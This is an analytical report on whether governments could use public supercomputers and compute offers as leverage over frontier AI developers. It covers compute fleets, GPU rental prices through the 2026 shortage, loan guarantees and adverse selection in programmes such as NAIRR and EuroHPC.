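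The fleets have grown considerably since then. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026, as OpenAI had done in each of the previous two years. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. If Anthropic got the same compute per watt as Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, 3.5 gigawatts would provide about 3 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips would raise that figure.

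### Capital expenditure and long-term commitments

Companies are spending enough to continue this growth. In April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned up to $725 billion of capital expenditure for the year, including up to $145 billion from Meta, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reported that by the end of October Amazon was forecasting $220 billion, Microsoft had lowered its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, and Alphabet had left its forecast unchanged. These sums also pay for things other than AI chips, such as buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

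For developers that rent compute, the closest measure of how much they have is how much they have committed to spend on it. The Indian Express reported from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to computing power and chips. The commitments include $121.3 billion to Google, $120.5 billion to SpaceX, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic has also signed deals with neoclouds, including $50 billion with Fluidstack and $41.3 billion with Lambda.

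Other published totals differ because they come from different documents and count different things. Reuters had earlier seen a draft prospectus that listed at least $518 billion of spending over a decade, about 80 percent of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the public filing of 26 October left out the total, and that MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion mixed firm commitments with possible spending. In November, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reported a total of $900.9 billion from a later filing.

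Spread evenly to 2045, the $895.4 billion would be about $47 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic may never use all the capacity, and some of the contracts can be ended early. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either side can end its agreement with Anthropic with 90 days' notice.

The firmer contracts limit governments' leverage, because public compute is valuable to a company bound by one only when it wants more hours than it has already contracted for. If Anthropic spends less than it promised with Google, for example, it must pay Google the difference. Suppose it has promised to buy a million chip-hours, needs only a million in total, and is offered a million free hours elsewhere by a government. Accepting them would save it nothing, because it would still have to pay Google.

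Anthropic says in its IPO filing that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its compute commitments should ease that shortage as new data centres open, so a government's offer of compute would probably be worth more to Anthropic before they open.

### What governments own

Governments and universities used to own most of the largest AI machines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They used company announcements, an established list of the world's fastest supercomputers and systematic web searches. They included a system if its AI chips were on a single campus and, when it first ran, it had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance.

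A system counts as private if a company owned it and public if a government body or university did. It counts as mixed if it had owners from both sectors, or if it was a private project that got more than a quarter of its funding from a government. The public share of total performance fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025, while the private share rose from less than 40 percent to about 80 percent.

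The performance of the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while that of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7. In 2019 the top system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, with 200,000 chips and an estimated $7 billion of hardware. The largest known public system was then El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which cost about $600 million and had 22 percent of Colossus's performance.

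The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and adding a single large system could noticeably change the shares. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share in 2025 was probably below 15 percent. Epoch AI's later ownership figures also suggest a small public share, since they attribute 71 percent of AI compute to five hyperscalers, leaving 29 percent for governments, neoclouds, Chinese companies and everyone else.

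The dataset also counts a company's cloud as private even when officials allocate time on it, as they largely do through the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR).

The table lists the main public programmes and machines. The NAIRR, British and European entries draw on a comparison of national programmes that the website veda.ng published in August 2026, and the figures for Frontier and El Capitan come from Pilz and colleagues. In October 2025, the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois.

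| Programme or machine | Money | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot (US) | about $100 million in donations over two years | buys none | running since January 2024 |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | £300 million for the first phase | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, plus the Dawn machine | both machines running |
| Edinburgh supercomputer (UK) | up to £750 million | – | cancelled, then announced again in 2025 |
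| EuroHPC (EU and partner states) | €10 billion for 2021–2027 | – | some machines running, at least nine more planned for AI |
| Frontier (US Energy Department) | $600 million | 38,000, or about 15,000 H100-equivalents | running since 2022 |
| El Capitan (US Energy Department) | $600 million | about 44,000 H100-equivalents | running |
| Solstice (US Energy Department) | – | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents | announced |

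Isambard-AI, Frontier and El Capitan together have about 64,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Solstice would have about four times as many as the three combined. Pilz and colleagues counted about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union in March 2025, including private systems. Their data had low coverage, so the real total was several times higher. The European Union has proposed "gigafactories" of more than 100,000 chips each, which are separate from the machines in the table.

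Government compute budgets are small compared with what hyperscalers spend. EuroHPC's €10 billion covers seven years and includes contributions from member states. Amazon's capital expenditure was $77.26 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent a similar amount to EuroHPC's entire budget about every two weeks.

The NAIRR differs from the rest because its compute comes partly from the companies a government might want to influence. Nvidia gave about $30 million in compute and software, Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits and OpenAI $1 million in access to its models. If the entire $100 million had gone to H100 time at $2.74 an hour, it would have kept about 2,100 of the chips running for the two years. A government can set conditions on how researchers use donated compute, but it can hardly threaten to withhold it from the company that donated it.

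It is hard to know how many hours of computing a government could offer, even on machines that exist. The veda.ng comparison points out that a chip may be announced, ordered, installed, assigned or in use, and that press releases often skip from the first stage to the last. The NAIRR reports its number of projects (840 by August 2026), and the EU reports its number of selected sites (19). Neither they nor Britain publish the hours delivered in a form that can be compared with spending.

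### What Isambard-AI could buy

Suppose Britain gave one developer free use of all of Isambard-AI for a year. Its 5,448 Nvidia GH200s contain chips of the same generation as the H100, so each counts as roughly one H100-equivalent. Running all year, they would supply 47.7 million chip-hours. With *m* at $2.74 and *g* at zero, Britain's leverage over a developer that could rent the same hours elsewhere, *q*(*m* − *g*), is about $131 million.

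Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that rate, $131 million is about 14 hours of revenue, or 0.16 percent of a year's. It is 0.2 percent of the annual rate of over $65 billion that Reuters reported for July. Isambard-AI's chips equal 0.3 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI added about 3,700 H100-equivalents a day on average that year, which is the equivalent of an Isambard-AI every day and a half.

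The machine would add little by these percentages, but a developer's decision also depends on what the conditions would cost. If Britain only wanted a few engineers to help its testers for a month, the cost might be $1 million, and even Anthropic would gain by accepting. Delaying a release would be much more expensive. If a delay cost Anthropic a tenth of its current revenue for as long as it lasted, the loss would be about $156 million a week. The whole of Isambard-AI would cover about six days of that delay, and Britain would have to turn away every researcher who uses the machine. A more plausible offer, a tenth of the machine's time, would cover about 14 hours of delay.

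A shortage of chips would make the offer more valuable. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, Isambard-AI's chip-hours would bring in about $272 million a year, though additional hours might earn more or less than the average, and some of the revenue would go on other costs. Even the full $272 million would pay for only about 12 days of the same delay.

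### A system with 100,000 Blackwell chips

The same calculation gives a very different result for a machine of Solstice's planned size, about $6 billion a year. Using the GB200's rating of 2.53 H100s, its 100,000 Blackwell chips would equal about 250,000 H100s, and the estimate assumes they run all year at $2.74 per H100-hour. Pricing the newer chips in proportion to their speed seems reasonable, since an August 2025 survey that Epoch AI cites put the GB200 at $3.30 an hour and the H100 at $1.30, almost the same ratio.

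Six billion dollars is about 7 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, and the chips would equal about a seventh of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Under the earlier assumption about the cost of a delay, the full machine would compensate a developer for almost nine months of delay, and a tenth of it for nearly four weeks. A government free to allocate such a machine as it chose might therefore get a substantial concession from a frontier developer.

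Whether the government would have that freedom depends on its agreements with the companies that build and finance the machine. Its position also weakens over time. If OpenAI quadruples its compute in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, its fleet will approach 7 million H100-equivalents, and the public system will be less than 4 percent of that size. The $6 billion does not shrink as the developer's fleet grows, but the cost of delaying a release probably rises with the developer's revenue. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose by $10 billion in October 2026 alone.

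### One large cluster or many scattered chips

The total number of chips a government or developer has can overstate how much compute it can use to train a single model. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, and slow connections between sites leave them idle. A developer with a million chips may not have 50,000 free chips that are connected well enough to train a model together.

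Public machines compare better with single campuses than with developers' total fleets. El Capitan has about 2.5 percent as much compute as OpenAI's total fleet, but 9 percent as much as Project Rainier, one of the largest single campuses at the end of 2025. Solstice would be more than half the size Rainier was then. However, larger campuses may exist by the time Solstice opens, since SpaceX plans to expand its second Colossus site to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

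Isambard-AI is too small to give the UK government much leverage over frontier developers. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,000 H100s, about three times as many chips as Isambard-AI has, and by the end of that year Meta had a cluster of 100,000.

Market prices also give some idea of what a large cluster is worth. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the first Colossus site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second. Dividing the payment by the first site's capacity alone gives about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, which overstates the price because the payment also covers part of the second site. Even at that price, a year of Isambard-AI would be worth about $272 million, only 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. A year of Solstice would be worth more than $12 billion.

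Developers can also train models without a single giant site. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 across several supercomputers, and they expect power shortages to make this more common. Much of a developer's work does not need one huge cluster. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that wants a large block of connected chips can often free one up by moving this work to smaller sites.

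## GPU rental prices from 2023 to 2026 and what scarcity did for governments

Most AI chips for rent are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia sells most of those. A government's offer of chips is more useful to a developer that cannot rent enough elsewhere, so governments should have more influence in a shortage. Between 2023 and 2026 the rental market went from shortage to surplus and back to shortage, then began to ease in late November 2026. These changes provide a natural experiment, but a rough one, because developers also became much richer over the same years.

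### The fall to $1.70 and the second shortage

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in late 2022 and was scarce throughout 2023. Records of rental prices from that year are incomplete. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked rents since 2023 but shared the figures only with clients until it published its H100 series in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis found that some customers renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rate they had signed two or three years before, so rents in the 2023 shortage were probably close to those in the 2026 shortage.

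GPU rental prices fell a long way after the first shortage. Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* attributes the fall to demand that had been temporarily inflated during that shortage. In October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported a finding by the company Cast AI that one type of H100 server cost 88 percent less to rent in September 2025 than in January 2024. Cast AI expected prices to drop sharply again in the following quarters.

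In SemiAnalysis' series, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand grew because companies began using AI agents, which work through long tasks and call a model many times for each one. Supply tightened because memory chips became much more expensive. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), half the providers it asked had none. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange such rentals, so it has a commercial interest in this market, but it also sees the deals directly.

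Short-term prices for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, moved much more. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) followed a price index from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. He reported that Blackwell prices rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.08 in mid-April, up 48 percent in 60 days, and reached $4.95 later that month. *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026) reported that the index climbed to $6.11 on 30 May, then fell by almost a third in three weeks. By 7 September it had reached a record high, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The table gives prices in dollars per chip-hour. The first two H100 prices are for SemiAnalysis' one-year contracts, the last comes from an index of completed rentals, and the rest are Ornn's.

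| Date | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | – |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.31 |
| Late April 2026 | – | $4.95 |
| 30 May 2026 | – | $6.11 |
| 21 June 2026 | – | $4.22 |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | – |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | – |

The market was probably at its tightest in October. Elon Musk told investors that SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI, had tried to rent chips elsewhere so it could use its own for training, but found none available, old or new, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. 고's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* reports that an executive at Nebius, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips), expected data centres opening in 2027 to sell all their capacity. Both companies rent out chips and benefit when customers expect a shortage, but SpaceX's failed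 search is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

### Why the published prices disagree

The table lists a lower price for a B200 than for an H100 in March 2026, although the B200 is more than twice as fast, because the two figures come from different kinds of rental. Most chips go to customers on privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. Spot prices apply to whatever capacity is free now, so they can double in weeks while the prices in existing contracts stay the same. SemiAnalysis put the spot price of an H100 at $2.82 in March, when one-year contracts ranged from $2.00 to $2.70.

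Providers usually advertise a fixed price for on-demand chips and change it only when demand is far too high or too low. In a shortage, the chips sell out while the advertised price stays the same, so a developer cannot tell from the price list that none are available.

Long GPU rental contracts normally cost less per hour than on-demand rental because they guarantee the provider's income. In April 2026, Silicon Data (2026), a company that sells price data, found that long contracts were hardly cheaper and sometimes more expensive. It concluded that buyers cared more about securing capacity than about saving money. This is evidence that some buyers valued an hour of GPU time at more than its market price.

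Estimates of a government's leverage depend on which rental price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two mid-October figures: an index of completed rentals, weighted toward large deals, at $2.74 an hour, and a median advertised price of $3.53. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* (2026) reports that Amazon was asking $5.97 for H100s in reserved blocks, up from $5.19 in August. A ministry that used Amazon's price would value ten million free hours at almost $60 million. A frontier developer able to rent at the transaction price would save about $27 million, and probably less, because the largest customers negotiate their own rates.

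Press reports also differ on how much rents rose in 2026. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an analysis of Ornn's data. Asianet Newsable reported from it that H200 rents had risen 160 percent since January and H100 rents 35 percent, but *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gave 143 and 54 percent. The Russian article seems to give figures for a different comparison. They range from 9 to 143 percent across chips, the same range that Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents stood above what they would have been if each chip had lost value steadily over six years. The rise since January is therefore more likely to be 160 percent for the H200 and 35 percent for the H100.

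### Where developers found chips

Developers first rationed the computing power they had. OpenAI scaled back its video generator, Sora, and moved the computing power to its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Anthropic counted peak-hour use more heavily against its subscribers' limits. A company that turns away paying customers for lack of chips would certainly value more chips, so the shortage was the best opportunity in years for a government with chips to offer.

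Anthropic responded mainly by renting from a competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Alderson (2026) notes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that the extra capacity allowed Anthropic to lift the peak-hour restrictions. Google, which owns more chips than any other company, soon signed a similar lease with xAI for 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month.

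Anthropic also turned to companies that had land and electricity but little experience in AI. The Indian Express reports that the former cryptocurrency miners TeraWulf and Hut 8 are building data centres for it. Miners and neoclouds could often deliver sooner than Amazon or Microsoft, which had backlogs. Anthropic looked into converting old coal plants, bought chips and cooling equipment itself to save time, and came to accept sites as small as 50 megawatts. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per H100, a site of that size could run about 34,000 chips. Britain's Isambard-AI has less than a sixth as many, so it would have been too small to qualify as a site. However, Anthropic also considered combining tiny amounts of computing power from separate deals.

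Every supplier that The Indian Express names is a private company. This is weak evidence that governments gained little from the shortage, because an account of signed deals would leave out a developer that asked a government for chips and didn't get them. Governments also had nothing comparable to sell. Even El Capitan, which the US government built for nuclear weapons work, has only about a seventh of Colossus 1's computing power.

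### What an extra hour was worth

The Colossus lease offers a rare chance to estimate *v*, the value of one more chip-hour to a developer that is short of chips. The price was at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, which counts only the capacity of Colossus 1. If the leased part of Colossus 2 added 50% more capacity, for example, the price would be $3.80.

Anthropic would not knowingly pay more for the hours than they were worth to it, so *v*, averaged over the whole block, was at least the price it paid. It could have been much higher, because a buyer keeps any value above the price. The price was below $5.70 and probably well above the $2.35 that ordinary customers had paid on one-year contracts in March. Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

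Anthropic's lease also looks expensive when measured by electricity use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, put the normal cost of renting a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. At that rate, the 300 megawatts that Alderson gives for the lease would cost $3 billion to $3.9 billion a year. Anthropic agreed to pay roughly four or five times as much, although here too the share of Colossus 2 makes the premium look larger than it was.

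The table converts other 2026 prices to the same unit by counting each Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100s. This is Epoch AI's rating for the GB200, and it is only approximately right for other Blackwell models.

| Price | Dollars per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's lease, counting Colossus 1 alone | 5.70 |
| Anthropic's lease, if Colossus 2 added half as much again | 3.80 |
| Google's lease, if the chips are GB200s, as Alderson guesses | 4.50 |
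| Amazon's B200 spot price of $14, early 2026 | 5.50 |
| SpaceX's spot quotes for Blackwell chips before late November | 5.90–6.10 |

Some of these prices are imperfect measures of how much buyers needed GPUs. Alderson points out that Google is a large shareholder in SpaceX and stood to gain if the lease made SpaceX look more valuable before its IPO. SpaceX's quotes were asking prices for small clusters. The estimates are still fairly close together, and they suggest that a GPU-hour was worth about $4 to $6 to buyers at the margin.

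That improved a public offer considerably, but not enough to secure major concessions. In the hypothetical example of a firm that loses $50 million for each week it delays a model, ten million free GPU hours worth $5.70 each would compensate it for about eight days of the two-week delay the state wanted.

### Could governments have used the shortage?

A government with idle chips in October 2026 could have asked for conditions without offering a discount. If it charged the market rent of $2.74 an hour to a developer that valued each hour at $5.70, it could still have asked for conditions that cost the developer up to about $3 an hour.

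But few governments have idle chips in a shortage. A shortage also makes it harder for the researchers who use a public machine to rent elsewhere, so the state gives up more by turning them away. Suppose the state values the research done with ten million GPU-hours at $20 million, and a developer would accept conditions costing it up to $57 million in exchange for free use of those hours. The state should make the offer if the conditions are worth more than $20 million to it. If a worse shortage adds $10 million to both figures, the developer will accept conditions costing up to $67 million, but the state will need conditions worth more than $30 million. Scarcity makes a deal more attractive only if the developer's need grows faster than that of the state's own users.

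Some public programmes, such as the NAIRR pilot, had no chips of their own to offer. Governments also could not easily obtain chips once a shortage had begun. A ministry that responded to rising rents in March 2026 by approaching cloud companies would have found no chips available before August or September. It would also have needed a budget and a public tender, and rents might well have been falling by the time it had chips to offer.

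### The easing of late November 2026

On 25 November SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its spot quotes for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, a drop of 20 to 35 percent. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), SpaceX was also looking for new customers for about 50,000 H200s because Anthropic might not renew its contract for them after mid-2027. Musk denied that Anthropic was leaving and said it was likely to want more capacity. CafeF reports that Anthropic's total payments were still growing and would reach about $3.1 billion a month from December, compared with $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) under the original lease.

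Sellers other than SpaceX were also under pressure. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* gives details from that report. One executive said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. The head of Featherless AI had signed leases for Blackwell chips at up to 20 percent below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy.

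According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers. Free public hours could therefore be worth something even to a developer that has committed to pay for more chips than it needs. If its contract allows subletting, the developer can move work to the public machine and rent out the chips this frees. The public hours are then worth whatever a subtenant will pay, which may not be much with more than twice as many sellers as buyers.

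The shortage had not clearly ended. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell by only 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November, and SemiAnalysis saw a slight recovery in the last few days. Analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX had merely brought small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google were already paying. New American limits on chip exports had also left some Asian markets with spare capacity, which is little evidence of weaker or stronger demand from frontier developers. The reports of falling multi-year rents matter more for those developers, because they rent most of their chips on long contracts, but the reports come from only a few people in the industry.

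### Falling prices and early purchases

When GPU rental prices fall, discounted public compute loses a larger percentage of its value to developers. If a state offers ten million H100 hours at $2.00 each when the market price is $2.74, the developer saves $7.4 million and will accept conditions costing up to that amount. If the market price then falls by 30 percent, to $1.92, the public hours cost more than private ones, and the developer would refuse them even with no conditions attached. Free hours would lose only 30 percent of their value, falling from $27.4 million to $19.2 million, but a safety test or a delayed release would cost the developer as much as before.

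Falling rental prices can weaken a government's leverage even after a deal is signed. A developer that receives its computing hours over a year can stop using the machine halfway through if the remaining discount no longer justifies meeting the remaining conditions. The government could guard against this by requiring the developer to meet its conditions first, for example by submitting a model for testing before it gets any chip time. But the government would then have to ask for less, because the developer would allow for the risk that prices fall before it receives the hours.

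A state that rented chips early would have gained from the second shortage. Suppose it had rented 10,000 H100s for three years in October 2025 at $1.70 an hour each, then the rate for a one-year contract. A year later, it could have offered a developer those 87.6 million hours a year at cost. With the market price at $2.74, the developer would have saved $91 million a year without a subsidy. If the developer could find no other chips and valued each hour at $5.70, the offer would have been worth $350 million a year to it.

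The same purchase in October 2026 could easily have lost money. If the state had signed at $2.74 an hour and rents then fell 30 percent, it would be paying $72 million a year more than the market rate. The best time to buy is when rents are low and nobody expects a shortage, but that is also when officials would find the purchase hardest to justify. In October 2025 they would have had to explain why they were signing a long contract while Cast AI and others were forecasting a further collapse in rents.

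Buying chips early gives a state bargaining power that money alone would not, but only while the market is sold out. If developers can still rent elsewhere, the state could rent out its chips and offer the $91 million as a grant, which would have the same effect on a developer's decision.

### When money is scarcer than chips

By the autumn of 2026, some companies had more trouble borrowing money than finding customers. Cloud companies borrow heavily to buy chips, which account for at least half of what a data centre needs to finance, according to an estimate in RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips*. Chips make poor security for a loan because they lose value, so banks prefer to lend against a long contract with a customer that is sure to pay.

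*The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) describes neoclouds' finances in late November. Banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave, a large neocloud, based on its contract with Meta. CoreWeave's own bonds due in 2031 were yielding about 18 percent, which means investors saw a serious risk of default. Nvidia had reduced its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neoclouds finding finance. Nscale, another neocloud, said it needed more cash after its debt rose from $137 million to $5.5 billion in three months.

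A government could offer such a company a guarantee, a promise to repay the lender if the company cannot. If a guarantee lowered the interest rate on a $5 billion loan from 18 to 6 percent (an invented figure), the borrower would save $600 million a year. A year's free use of all of Isambard-AI is worth only about $131 million at market rents. Alternatively, the government could sign a long contract for the capacity itself and resell it. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers already rent capacity from neoclouds and resell it to AI developers, which lets the neoclouds borrow cheaply because lenders trust the hyperscalers to pay.

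Falling rents make public chips less valuable to a developer, but they can strengthen this kind of offer. Lenders become more nervous about a neocloud's future income, so a guarantee saves the neocloud more.

The conditions would still have to influence the frontier developers. A government could require the neocloud to meet security standards in its data centres, or to rent only to developers that let a state institute test their models. A developer that urgently needed the data centre might agree, but one with other suppliers would rent elsewhere. The largest developers have little need for a guarantee themselves. Anthropic, for example, raised $63 billion of debt in one week before its flotation. The companies most eager for public credit would be those that private lenders trusted least, and a government that guaranteed their loans would take on the default risk for which investors wanted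 18 percent.

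## Who uses public supercomputers in Europe, Britain and the United States

Governments that attach conditions to free compute may attract mainly the users who find those conditions easiest to accept, much as state loan guarantees attract the borrowers private lenders trust least. The conditions are far more burdensome for frontier developers than for universities and start-ups, so they might bind only academics and small firms. Usage records are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence for it because the rules already keep most frontier developers from getting free time.

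### Adverse selection in a compute programme

The idea of adverse selection comes from insurance. People who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy health insurance. An insurer that cannot identify them has to charge everyone more, and the higher price drives healthy customers away. George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* showed how a similar process could ruin a market in used cars, because sellers know more about their cars than buyers do.

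For a compute offer, let *B* be what the offer is worth to a particular developer and *C*, as before, what the conditions cost it. The developer accepts when *B* ≥ *C*. Let *R* be what the state would gain from that developer's compliance, such as the harm a safety test would be expected to prevent. The offer suffers from adverse selection when

average *R* among eligible developers with *B* ≥ *C* < average *R* among all eligible developers.

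Suppose ten developers are eligible, nine small and one large. Compliance would be worth $1 million to the state from each small developer and $91 million from the large one. If only the small developers accept, the average value of compliance is $1 million among those who accept and $10 million among all ten. Officials can report that 90 percent of eligible developers took part, but the state has secured only 9 percent of the possible benefit.

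In the strict sense, adverse selection also requires hidden information. A ministry can see that Anthropic is larger than a university, and could in principle offer it a better deal, but it cannot easily tell which of two similar companies already tests its models carefully. The careful company can accept a testing condition with almost no change to its practices, while the careless one may refuse. Even among companies of the same size, those that accept therefore tend to be the ones that least need the condition.

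### Who gets the hours

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, buys supercomputers with European governments and allocates part of the computing time on them. By January 2026 it had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC's *AI Factories Update* (2026). A node is one server. About a third of EuroHPC's nodes contain GPUs, usually four each, and the rest have only ordinary processors.

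The average award was therefore about 62,000 node-hours. Even if all of those had been on GPU nodes, the award would have provided roughly 240,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 27 GPUs for a year. A few very large projects probably raise the average above the typical award. EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025) highlights mostly scientific achievements, including a simulation of the whole Earth system at a resolution of about one kilometre.

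Companies have a separate route to EuroHPC's machines through the AI Factories, which also provide technical support. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) reserves up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's share of machine time for industrial innovation and up to 25 percent for AI in science. The industrial hours are free for small and medium-sized companies. "Playground" access gives beginners a small allocation. "Fast Lane" access provides up to 50,000 GPU-hours, according to LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer centre in Finland, and "Large Scale" access provides more.

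At $2.74 an hour, 50,000 GPU-hours would be worth $137,000 if every chip were an H100, but many of EuroHPC's chips are older. The whole industrial track is also small. If EuroHPC controlled half the time on every machine, 30 percent of its share would be about 4,500 of the 30,324 GPUs it had running in January 2026. Even if all 4,500 were H100s, they would be less than 0.3 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

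Demand for time on public supercomputers is still strong among small companies. CESGA, a supercomputing centre in Spain, reports that a European call for generative AI projects by small firms reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours. It is less clear how much machine time such companies get. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that small and medium-sized companies made up 10.2 percent of participants in EuroHPC's research grants, but this figure does not cover use of its computers. The evaluation also suggests making project data on EuroHPC's website easier to retrieve and analyse.

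Public compute in Britain also mainly serves researchers. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, Britain and the United States, found that most public compute programmes mainly serve research communities. It classes Britain's AI Research Resource among the programmes designed specifically for AI. The British government also intended to use the resource itself, and promised priority access to its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) when it set up the institute in November 2023. The average size of a British award is unknown.

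*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) lists the users of the US NAIRR pilot as researchers, educators, students, non-profit groups and some small businesses. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the pilot's 26 partners and the government's machines together provided computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s. If all 840 projects ran at once, each would have the equivalent of about six H100s.

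| Programme | Main users | Recorded use or award size | Could a frontier developer get free time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC research access | universities, institutes and public bodies | 2,334 projects, averaging 62,000 node-hours (all EuroHPC tracks) | possibly, if based in an eligible country and willing to publish |
| AI Factories, Fast Lane | small and medium-sized companies | up to 50,000 GPU-hours | no |
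| AI Research Resource (UK) | mainly researchers | – | – |
| NAIRR pilot (US) | researchers, educators and some small businesses | 840 projects | no |

### Barred or unwilling

The NAIRR pilot admits businesses only if they are small and hold federal grants, which rules out OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both companies take part as donors. Because they cannot apply, their absence from the list of recipients is not evidence of how they would respond to an offer of compute with conditions attached.

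In Europe, eligibility for the industrial track depends on where a company is located. EuroHPC JU's list of eligible countries includes Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but not the United States. A large company in an eligible country may use the AI Factories, but it has to pay, so one that doesn't use them may be staying away because it sees no discount.

The older research track is the closest thing to a real test. Nagar and Eaves write that companies can use EuroHPC machines for free if they commit to publishing the results. A London laboratory might be able to apply on those terms. But according to EuroHPC JU, peer review takes four months for a regular project and six for an extremely large one. That wait would probably deter a company racing to release a model before it even considered the publication requirement.

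To test whether frontier developers would accept demanding conditions in return for public compute, a programme would have to let them apply, offer them a valuable discount and attach such a condition. None of these programmes has done all three. The data show that the conditions on these machines apply mostly to academics and small firms, but they don't show that frontier developers have refused them.

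Governments have good reasons to keep the largest companies off public supercomputers. Davies and Vipra warn that public compute could subsidise and entrench incumbents, and they recommend protecting compute strategies from industry lobbying. A government that wanted to use public compute to influence frontier developers would have to admit the companies these safeguards are meant to exclude.

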